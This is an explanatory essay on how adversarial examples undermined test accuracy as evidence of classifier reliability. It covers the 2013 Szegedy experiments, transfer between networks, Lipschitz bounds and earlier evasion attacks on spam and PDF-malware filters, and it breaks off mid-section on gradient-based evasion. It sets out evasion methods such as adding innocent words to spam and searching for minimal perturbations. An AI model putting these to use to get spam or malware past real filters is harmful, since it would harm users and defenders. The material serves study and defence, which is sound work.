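# How adversarial examples ended reliance on test accuracy as evidence of reliability

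## What a test score was taken to show before 2013

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model err. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a change too small to see could make an accurate image classifier get almost any photograph wrong. Until then, researchers had treated a high score on images not used in training as the main evidence that a classifier worked. Adversarial examples do not contradict the mathematical guarantee that this score carried, but they showed that people had been inferring more from the score than it guaranteed.

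### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The picture is represented as a row of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel for a colour image), usually scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a neural network, the function is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters.

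The programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a labelled image, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. AlexNet's loss was in effect the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then recomputes the slopes and repeats. Krizhevsky and colleagues used batches of 128 images and went through 1.2 million training images about 90 times, or about 840,000 steps, which took five to six days on two graphics cards.

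A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones, because a network with enough weights can memorise the images it was trained on. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit-reading network that made no errors on its training images but got 1.64% of new ones wrong. Researchers therefore hold some labelled images back, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the held-out set. The share of unaltered held-out images that the model gets right is its clean accuracy, or test accuracy, and the share it gets wrong is its test error. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on.

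Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of three datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as birds and planes, also with 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet used in its annual contest has about 1.2 million training photographs from the web in 1,000 categories, plus 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

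### What the statistics guarantee

The guarantee depends on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that training images, test images and any images the classifier later receives all come independently from the same probability distribution. Test images are then new to the model but, according to *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018), have the same statistical properties as the training images.

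Given that assumption, each test image works like a toss of the same biased coin. The classifier errs with some unknown probability *R*, and the share of errors in *n* tosses, written *R̂*, is an estimate of it. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, limits how far off the estimate can be:

$$P\left(|\hat{R} - R| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

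*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that any two of the confidence, the number of images and the margin *t* determine the third. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so 20,000*t*² equals the logarithm of 40, about 3.69, and *t* is about 0.0136. If a classifier gets 150 of the 10,000 images wrong, its measured error is 1.5%, and with 95% confidence its true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of that. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

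The margin given by Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the number of weights, the size of the images or how the network reaches its answers. A network with 60 million parameters that nobody can interpret therefore gets the same guarantee as a ten-line program, which is a large part of the formula's appeal. The margin is also somewhat conservative. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the contest's test results for the AlexNet entry that used only the contest's training data, and put its error between 16.04% and 16.80% at 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval about 60% wider.

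For a test score to be a good estimate, the classifier must also be fixed before the test images are brought in, as it is in the proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). Someone who tries fifty models on the test set and reports the best has broken this condition. The ImageNet organisers guarded against this by withholding the test labels, so the headline scores of the period were mostly good estimates of accuracy on new images from the same distribution.

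### Average error and worst-case error

What they estimated was the standard risk, the average error over the distribution. Write *D* for the distribution, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, and let the error ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, gives the usual definition, there under the name of population risk:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

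Studying stability requires a way to measure how much an image has changed. Let *r* be the list of changes to the pixels. The ℓ2 norm of *r* is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. If the changes to a three-pixel image are (0.03, −0.04, 0), the ℓ2 norm is 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04.

In an image with many pixels, the ℓ2 norm of a change can be much larger than its ℓ∞ norm. Shifting each of MNIST's 784 pixels by 0.04 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04 but an ℓ2 norm of 1.12. The choice of norm therefore affects which images count as close. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, measured distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s, and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 by 4.8 and left it clearly recognizable as a 4. By the ℓ2 norm,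 then, a noisy 4 can be further from the original than some 9s are from some 4s. The ℓ∞ norm gives the sensible order, since the noise measures 0.3 and any two different digits are at least 0.76 apart.

Now fix a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. The robust risk is the average, over the same distribution, of the worst error within the budget around each image:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x+r), y)\right]$$

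For robust risk, an image counts as an error if at least one permitted change fools the classifier. Making no change is always permitted, so robust risk can never be lower than standard risk. A test score therefore gives a lower bound on robust risk, within sampling error, but no upper bound.

A contrived example shows this. Suppose a camera records only even brightness values on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a classifier labels a picture correctly when all its values are even and wrongly when any value is odd. The classifier would score 100% on ten thousand photographs from this camera, or on ten million, and Hoeffding's margin correctly bounds its standard risk, which is zero. But changing one pixel's value by 1, about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1, would make the classifier mislabel any of these pictures. Its robust risk is therefore 100%, and no number of photographs from that camera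 could reveal it.

The inequality also applies to robust risk. The worst error around an image is also either 0 or 1, so anyone who could compute it for 10,000 test images would know the robust risk to within the same 1.4 points. But computing it is hard. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could only go up or down by a fixed amount, that one digit would have 2⁷⁸⁴ altered versions, a number with 237 digits. The standard test tries only the unaltered image. In the terms of *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), training on one set and testing on another reveals average-case performance, not worst-case performance.

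### The mood of 2012 to 2015

Few people were thinking about worst cases in 2012, because average performance had only just become good. The ImageNet contest let a classifier make five guesses per photograph and counted an error when none was right, a measure known as top-5 error. AlexNet won that year with an error of 15.3%, and the next entry had 26.2%. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers had believed a vision system needed careful design by hand and could never be learned from labelled examples alone. Within a year or two those researchers had switched to neural networks. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

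By 2012, researchers were comparing networks' test scores with human performance. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported 23 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, a rate of 0.23%, compared with about 0.2% for people. It also reported an error of 0.54% on a set of traffic signs, half the human rate. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet and called it the first result to surpass human-level performance, which it put at 5.1%.

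The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images for Russakovsky and colleagues. A second person, who practised on 100 images, got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. Sampling error on 1,500 images is about a point in either direction, so the machine's lead of 0.16 points over the first annotator does not show that it was better even at this task. The 5.1% figure still became widely used as the human benchmark, as *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) recounts. He and colleagues claimed less than the people who repeated their result. They wrote that it did not mean machine vision outperformed human vision in general, and noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Their network had a top-5 error of 49% on letter openers.

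"Human-level" described an average over one collection of photographs, and it encouraged at least two inferences that the statistics did not support. One was that the collection was representative of the world. Goodfellow later gave the example of a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, for which a leading vision model produced only the tag "material". Benchmark photographs tend to be cleaner than that, and if later inputs come from a different distribution, the i.i.d. assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

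The other inference was that a network with a high score would also be stable under small changes to an image. The score did not establish this, even if every later photograph came from the same distribution. A person who can name what is in a photograph can still name it after a change that nobody can see, and it was presumably natural to assume the same of a machine with the same score. The word "robust" added to the confusion. Cireşan and colleagues applied it to their networks because the error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (15.91% ± 0.22) when they retrained from different random starting weights. This showed that repeated training gave consistent results on the same test images.

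Theory seemed to support the same conclusion. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) list smoothness as the most basic assumption in most machine learning, meaning that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical outputs. Their definition applies to the function *to be learned*, which is the true relation between pictures and labels. That relation is smooth because a photograph of a bus is still a photograph of a bus after invisible alterations, but this does not establish that a trained network is smooth too. Bengio and colleagues worried that smoothness would not let a learner generalize far enough from its training examples. As Szegedy and colleagues observed, arguments of this kind assumed that learners would generalize correctly to inputs very near those examples.

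"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives the clearest statement of the belief that an accurate network would withstand small perturbations, "because small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". But the fact that an image's category stays the same doesn't show that a network's answer will, and a test score doesn't show it either. The paper also refuted this belief, so its account is weaker evidence of what everyone thought in 2012 than a survey from the time would be. The belief did have some basis. Training on randomly shifted, scaled or recoloured copies of images improved networks of the period, and small random shifts alone cut the CIFAR-10 error of Cireşan and colleagues from 28% to 20%. However, they measured that gain on unaltered test images, and the alterations in training were random. A network can classify an image correctly after nearly every change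 up to a given size and still fail on one.

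## The 2013 experiments on image classifiers

Random alterations almost never produce the particular change that makes a classifier fail, so finding one takes a deliberate search. Szegedy and colleagues ran such a search on several networks and reported that it succeeded for every image they tried. The search tested the assumption that around each correctly classified training image there is some small radius within which the network gives every picture a high probability of the correct class, a form of smoothness.

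### From 2011 to publication

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, was trying to understand how a classifier worked, not looking for a weakness. According to *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), a set of notes on a Stanford lecture by Goodfellow, he altered a picture step by step until the network classified it as a different object. He presumably expected the picture to begin to resemble that object, but to a human eye it did not change, which looks at first like a bug in the program.

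That story is second-hand, though it fits what Szegedy told the data company Scale AI in an interview. He recalled finding adversarial examples in 2011 and not publishing them for "almost two years" because he was too lazy. Goodfellow later became a co-author, and his earliest written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. Goodfellow also says such a finding could wait because, until about 2013, classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few people were interested in a contrived one.

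Szegedy and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Szegedy instead published a joint paper on 21 December 2013, which Wojciech Zaremba had proposed as a collection of odd findings from several people. Some of the others withdrew their contributions as not interesting enough, and adversarial examples made up most of the rest. The other remaining finding concerned single units inside a network. Researchers had been interpreting a unit by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images collected for a random mixture of units looked just as meaningful.

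"Intriguing properties of neural networks" began as a collection of curiosities, which helps to explain why its experiments do not involve an attacker with aims, limited knowledge or limited resources. Yet Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it. He notes that Biggio and colleagues had published a similar attack earlier in 2013. Readers came to treat the paper as security research only later. The International Conference on Learning Representations made it runner-up to Kingma and Welling's "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes" for its first Test of Time award, and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

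### The search for the smallest change

Training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the images alone. The 2013 search holds the weights fixed and adjusts one image. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image made of *m* numbers between 0 and 1, and *l* a wrong label chosen in advance. The task is to find the smallest change *r* that produces that label:

$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

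The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is still a picture. The condition on the label is awkward, because a label either changes or does not, and gives the search no slope to follow. The loss does have a slope. It falls smoothly as the network gives *l* a higher probability, so the search can drop the condition on the label and add the loss as a penalty:

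$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 + C\cdot \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The number *C* sets how much a wrong label is worth in terms of size. If *C* is zero, only size counts and the best change is no change. If *C* is very large, the search will accept a big alteration to make the network confident in *l*. The useful value is the smallest one that still flips the label. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, who repeated the experiment on other networks, spell out how to find it:

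1. Start with a tiny *C* and keep doubling it, solving the problem afresh each time, until the network labels *x* + *r* as *l*.
2. Try a value halfway between the largest *C* known to fail and the smallest known to succeed, starting from the change found last.
3. Repeat until the gap between those two values is negligible, and keep the last change that worked.

Szegedy and colleagues applied the weight to the size of the change *r* instead of to the loss. They wrote that they looked for the smallest workable weight, but this must be a slip, because in that position the largest workable weight gives the smallest change.

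To solve each of these problems, both groups used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. Like gradient descent, it follows the slopes of a function downhill, here with respect to the pixels. It also estimates from its recent steps how those slopes are changing, which lets it take longer and better-aimed steps. The "box" constraint keeps each pixel in range. The method is practical because the only unknowns are the pixel values. Tabacof and Valle had 784 for a digit and 146,523 for a photograph, whereas training AlexNet meant setting 60 million weights.

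Computing the slopes requires the network's weights, so this is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full access to the model. A successful attack shows that a damaging change exists, which is enough to contradict the smoothness assumption, but it doesn't show that an outsider could find that change. The search can also miss smaller damaging changes, because a network's loss has many separate dips and the search settles into whichever one it reaches. The sizes it reports are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest damaging change.

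### Photographs that became ostriches

For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues set the wrong label to "ostrich". They show a series of photographs that the network had classified correctly, among them the bright yellow school bus that Communications of the ACM picked out in a later account. Beside each stands an altered copy that looks the same, and AlexNet labelled every copy an ostrich. The paper measures a change by its distortion, the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value:

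$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^2}$$

The average over 64 images was 0.0065. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, that is less than two steps.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" states that its examples were chosen strictly at random, without selecting among the results. If the 64 images were 64 tries without a failure, as the paper implies, then the coin-tossing argument behind an ordinary test score gives 95% confidence that the search would succeed on more than 95% of the photographs that AlexNet gets right. A few striking pictures picked from thousands of attempts would not support this conclusion.

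They also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a simple car detector on top of it, and small changes to randomly chosen pictures of cars made the detector miss the cars. QuocNet's main training had used no labels, so the weakness was not limited to networks trained entirely on labelled pictures.

The paper includes pictures for both of these large networks and an average distortion for AlexNet, but no table of error rates for either. Tabacof and Valle later filled part of this gap by testing OverFeat, which came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 14.2%. They took 25 correctly classified photographs from five categories and made five adversarial images from each, targeting five wrong labels, for a total of 125. The pixel changes had a standard deviation of about 1.9 brightness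 steps, close to the AlexNet figure.

### Handwritten digits

The detailed measurements come from MNIST, where networks are small enough to train in many versions. The 2013 tables include six digit models. Three are linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values for each digit. They differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two are networks with a pair of intermediate layers, and the sixth is built on an autoencoder, a layer trained to reconstruct its own input. None is convolutional, meaning built like AlexNet from small filters that scan the whole picture. For each model, Szegedy and colleagues searched for changes to the training images that made the model misclassify every one, and recorded the average distortion.

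| Model | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion at 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The network with two layers of 100 units makes less than a quarter as many test errors as the best linear classifier, yet a slightly smaller change to the images is enough to make it misclassify them. Choosing the network for its test score would have greatly improved accuracy on unaltered images without making the classifier any more stable. The network had also classified all of these training images correctly before they were altered, so it was failing on images very close to ones it had already learned.

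The digit results are weaker than the photograph results in that the changes are visible, though a person can still read the altered digits without difficulty. A distortion of 0.058 over 784 pixels is an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6, more than half the distance of 2.83 that Goodfellow measured between the closest 4 and 9. Tabacof and Valle note the same contrast between digits and photographs. They also tested a convolutional digit network, a type missing from the 2013 tables. It had a test error of 0.8%, and their search produced adversarial versions of 125 randomly sampled digits that it had classified correctly.

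To test whether any disturbance of this size would do the same damage, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise, drawn independently for each pixel. Noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, gave the network with two layers of 100 units an error of only 5%. With noise of size 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with none of the adversarial digits, which were perfectly readable. A careful engineer who had tested these networks with random noise would have concluded that they were very robust.

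### Transfer to other networks

These results might still have been specific to the networks tested. A model with many weights can fit accidents of its training data, so perhaps each network had its own weak points. In that case, a change that fooled one network should have no special effect on another. The paper therefore tested for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool a different one.

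Adversarial images transferred between the six digit models, but unevenly. Images made for the network with 200 units per layer gave the network with 100 units an error of 20.3%, while images made the other way round gave 6.6%. The autoencoder model got only 2% and 2.7% of these two sets of images wrong. Transfer was strongest between linear classifiers, where images made for the one with stronger weight decay gave the one with weak weight decay an error of about 87%. The two layered networks had their highest errors, 47% and 48%, on images made for the linear classifier with extreme weight decay. Those images also had the largest changes, at 0.14, so their error rates are not strictly comparable with the others. But size alone does not explain the errors, since random noise of 0.1 gave the same two networks an error of 0%.

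These models had all learned from the same 60,000 digits. To remove that common factor, Szegedy and colleagues split the training set in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. This time they altered images from the test set and gave each network the images made to fool the other. They then repeated the test with each change enlarged in the same direction to a distortion of 0.1.

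| Test images | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Made to defeat the other network, about 0.06 | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Made to defeat the other network, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 43% |

At the original distortion size, more than nine in ten of these images failed to transfer, so saying that adversarial examples "fool other networks" overstates the result. But they still caused clearly more errors than random noise did, and far more at a distortion of 0.1. Two networks trained on entirely different images had become sensitive in related directions, so overfitting to one particular training set cannot be the whole cause.

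A third network, with a different number of units, had trained on the same half as A. Images made for A, with the distortion increased to 0.1, gave it an error of 98%, against 43% for B. In this small comparison, the images transferred better between networks that shared training data than between networks that shared a design. The paper did not test transfer on ImageNet, and nobody had yet measured it between large image networks. Transfer matters in practice because an attacker without access to a model's weights can build a substitute and make images that fool it, which may also fool the original. Goodfellow describes this as the basis of many later attacks of this kind, called black-box attacks.

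If the weak points were shared and systematic, training on them might help. In an early form of adversarial training, Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A digit network with two layers of 100 units then reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weak decay alone. The error fell only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's internal layers. This result measured accuracy on unaltered images, and they did not report how well the retrained network withstood a new search for adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that running L-BFGS inside the training loop took too much computation for extensive experiments. They reduced the computation with a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method.

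### How far each layer can stretch a change

The paper also asks how a tiny change to the input can grow into a large change in the output. A network passes an image through its layers in turn, and each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The most it can enlarge any difference is its Lipschitz constant. Writing φₖ for the operation of layer *k*, this is the smallest number *L*ₖ for which

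$$\|\phi_k(x+r)-\phi_k(x)\| \le L_k\|r\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r$$

The next layer can enlarge the result again, so a network of *K* layers enlarges a difference by at most the product *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*_K. Most layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add a constant and replace negative numbers with zero. Adding a constant does not change the difference between two inputs, and replacing negatives with zero cannot enlarge it. The matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, is therefore an upper bound on *L*ₖ, and a computer can calculate it from the weights alone.

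Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can amplify a change in its input, and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000. The bounds therefore allow a change of length 0.01 in the image to move the network's final scores by as much as 7,900, which would be enough to change any label to any other.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" notes that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, so the bounds alone do not explain why such examples occur. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two positive numbers by 10 and divide the second by 10, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer stretches some input tenfold, so the product of their bounds is 100, yet together they return every input unchanged. The product can overstate how much a network stretches its inputs because the input that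 one layer stretches most need not be what the previous layer outputs.

Small enough bounds would guarantee that slight changes to an image cannot alter its label. A change of length *d* moves the scores by at most *Ld* in total, so it can close the gap between two of them by at most √2·*Ld*. If the correct label's score leads the next by a margin γ, no change shorter than γ/(√2·*L*) can alter the label. With *L* at 790,000 and a lead of 10, this protects the image only against changes shorter than about 0.00001, which is much less than one brightness step in one pixel and too small to be useful. The paper suggested penalising the bounds during training to reduce them, but did not test the idea.

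### Rare in the test set, close to every image

A network that does well on new images is usually thought to have learned something general about them. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" raised the question of how such a network could misclassify pictures that nobody can tell apart from those images. Its tentative answer was that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies near virtually every test image. Similarly, there is a fraction between any two points on a line, but a point picked at random from the line has zero probability of being one. The researchers did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

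The comparison with fractions cannot be literally true, as the Lipschitz argument in the same paper shows. Every image that the network classifies correctly with a clear lead has some safe zone around it, however small. By the same reasoning, every image that it mislabels with a clear lead is surrounded by others that it mislabels. But numbers that aren't fractions lie arbitrarily close to every fraction. The comparison only makes sense as a loose picture of very small pockets of error scattered everywhere.

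Tests soon counted against even the loose version. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to their adversarial images, a hundred times for each image and noise level, and checked whether the classifier still gave the wrong label. Only noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial change moved the images completely out of the pockets, whereas slight noise should have restored the correct label if the pockets were tiny. The classifier's labels for unaltered images were more resistant to noise, so the regions of error were substantial but less stable than the regions around ordinary pictures.

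Goodfellow and colleagues gradually changed an image of a digit in one damaging direction and found that the classifier gave wrong answers over a long, unbroken stretch. They concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. If errors occurred only at isolated points, they argued, transfer would be very hard to explain, because separately trained networks would have to share the same points. They also argued, more bluntly than the 2013 paper, that a classifier with an excellent test score may not have learned the concepts behind its labels. They compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village" that holds up only on natural data.

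The other part of the guess has held up better. Adversarial examples are rare among naturally sampled images and random alterations of them, yet nearly every image has one close by. Both can be true without fine pockets, as long as the damaging directions are a small share of all the directions in which an image with thousands of pixels can change.

It is still not settled how classifiers divide up the space around an image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes broad regions of error, but *Multi-attacks* (2023) suggests that there are also a very large number of them. In its experiments, adding a single change to more than a hundred photographs caused each to be given a wrong label that had been chosen arbitrarily for it. With 1,000 possible labels, a hundred photographs allow 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, different assignments. If some change exists for every assignment, the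 space around an image must contain at least roughly that many distinct regions. The paper calls this a toy theory, and nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of the assignments. But if it is even roughly right, no defence could work by finding and correcting the regions of error one at a time.

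## The historical record of earlier attacks and missed failures

Researchers working on spam filters had been deliberately making accurate classifiers fail for almost ten years before "Intriguing properties of neural networks" appeared. They studied these failures because spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. By 2005 they had published a way to search for the smallest change that would make a classifier fail, an attack that needed no access to the classifier's weights, and a criticism that most evaluations ignored attackers.

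### Spam filters, 2002 to 2006

Many spam filters of the period were linear classifiers. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, gives each word a weight, which is the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A word ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the total by about 2.3, so a spammer who knows enough such words can add them to a blocked message to bring its total under the threshold.

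People disagreed about whether a spammer could know which words a filter treated as innocent. Paul Graham, a programmer who had popularised these filters, argued in December 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms of their work. Those differ for every recipient, and he thought spammers could not find them out. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that bear on this argument. Graham-Cumming had presented both attacks, which targeted his own filter, POPFile, at an MIT conference in 2004.

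The first attack added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second also started with random words, but each message included a remote image that sent a report if the message arrived. Another learning program used those reports to learn which words helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. He called this attack impractical, and a user can stop it by turning off remote images. Still, it countered Paul Graham's argument by showing that a spammer who gets feedback can discover the innocent words without knowing anything about the recipient.

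In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They started from the observation that nearly all learning algorithms assume that the source of the data does not react to the classifier. Their adversary does react. Given a spam message *x* that the filter *f* blocks, it looks for the cheapest altered message *x′* that the filter lets through, where *W* is the cost of the alterations:

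$$\min_{x'}\ W(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=\text{legitimate}$$

Dalvi and colleagues called the solution the "minimum cost camouflage" of *x*. If every added word has the same cost, an attacker facing a naive Bayes filter can simply add the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, in order, until the message's score drops below the threshold. Szegedy and colleagues later posed almost the same problem, with pixels in place of words and the ℓ2 norm as the cost.

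They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the adversary could only replace words with synonyms. Because spam made up a sixth of the collection, the filter's overall accuracy under the first attack fell only from about 97% to 83%, even though it caught no spam.

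Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated these alterations, and it missed 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack. But they assumed an adversary who knew everything about the original filter and nothing about the new one, a combination that favored the defender. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, who took up the problem next, called these assumptions unrealistic and asked what an attacker could do with less knowledge.

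In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are chosen to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. On 10,000 later messages, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam, so anyone choosing by test score would have chosen it.

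They then measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and the attacker could choose them without sending the filter any messages. An attacker who could send test messages did better still. This attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the filter's threshold. Adding any reasonably innocent word to the blocked version gets it through, so the attacker can find such words by testing the dictionary one word at a time. A longer procedure also ranks the words by strength.

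| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guess, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083 test messages) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was a little harder to beat than naive Bayes when an attacker could only guess, but much easier when the attacker could send test messages, because it had given some words very large weights. Its most innocent word could lower a message's total by 63% of the amount needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes, and the test score did not reflect this difference.

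Retraining on altered messages was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found that worked, and it brought both filters back to about their original performance. They said the value of retraining would depend on doing it faster than spammers found new words.

A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), proves that an attacker can get close to the smallest change that evades a filter just by sending test messages. For a linear filter that registers only whether each word is present, the paper's algorithm always finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. It starts with a legitimate message that passes and treats every difference between that message and the spam as a change. It then removes changes, or replaces two with one, as long as the result still passes. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median evasion took 23 changes against naive Bayes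 and 10 against maximum entropy, and none was more than 50% above the minimum. The median attack took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. The algorithm could not start in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, because it could not find an initial pair of messages on opposite sides of the threshold.

By 2006 there were enough kinds of attack to need classifying. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and possible defences. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, describes the categories that grew from it. An attacker may tamper with the training data or only with later inputs. The attacker may aim to get something past the system, make it useless to its legitimate users, or extract private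 information, and may target particular inputs or any input. In these terms, an adversarial example is a later input that gets past the system. In a later journal article, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked how to tell whether a learning system is good enough to use under attack.

### Malicious PDF files and a false reassurance

All these successes were against linear classifiers, where finding the damaging change amounts to sorting a list of weights. Biggio and Roli recount that many security researchers came to think nonlinear classifiers might be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files around a nonlinear support vector machine, which judges a new file by its similarity to certain training files. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They said they had no rigorous explanation for this "surprising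 robustness", but suspected the nonlinear transformation inside the classifier was too hard to invert.

Biggio and Roli point out that the attack was in effect an attack on linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed list of weights to sort, but its gradient gives the most damaging direction at any particular input. Later in 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov) applied this idea.

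Let *g*(*x*) be the classifier's score for a file, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Biggio and colleagues set a limit *d*<sub>max</sub> on the distance *d* between the original and altered files, and looked for the lowest score within it:

$$\min_{x'}\ g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x')\le d_{\max}$$

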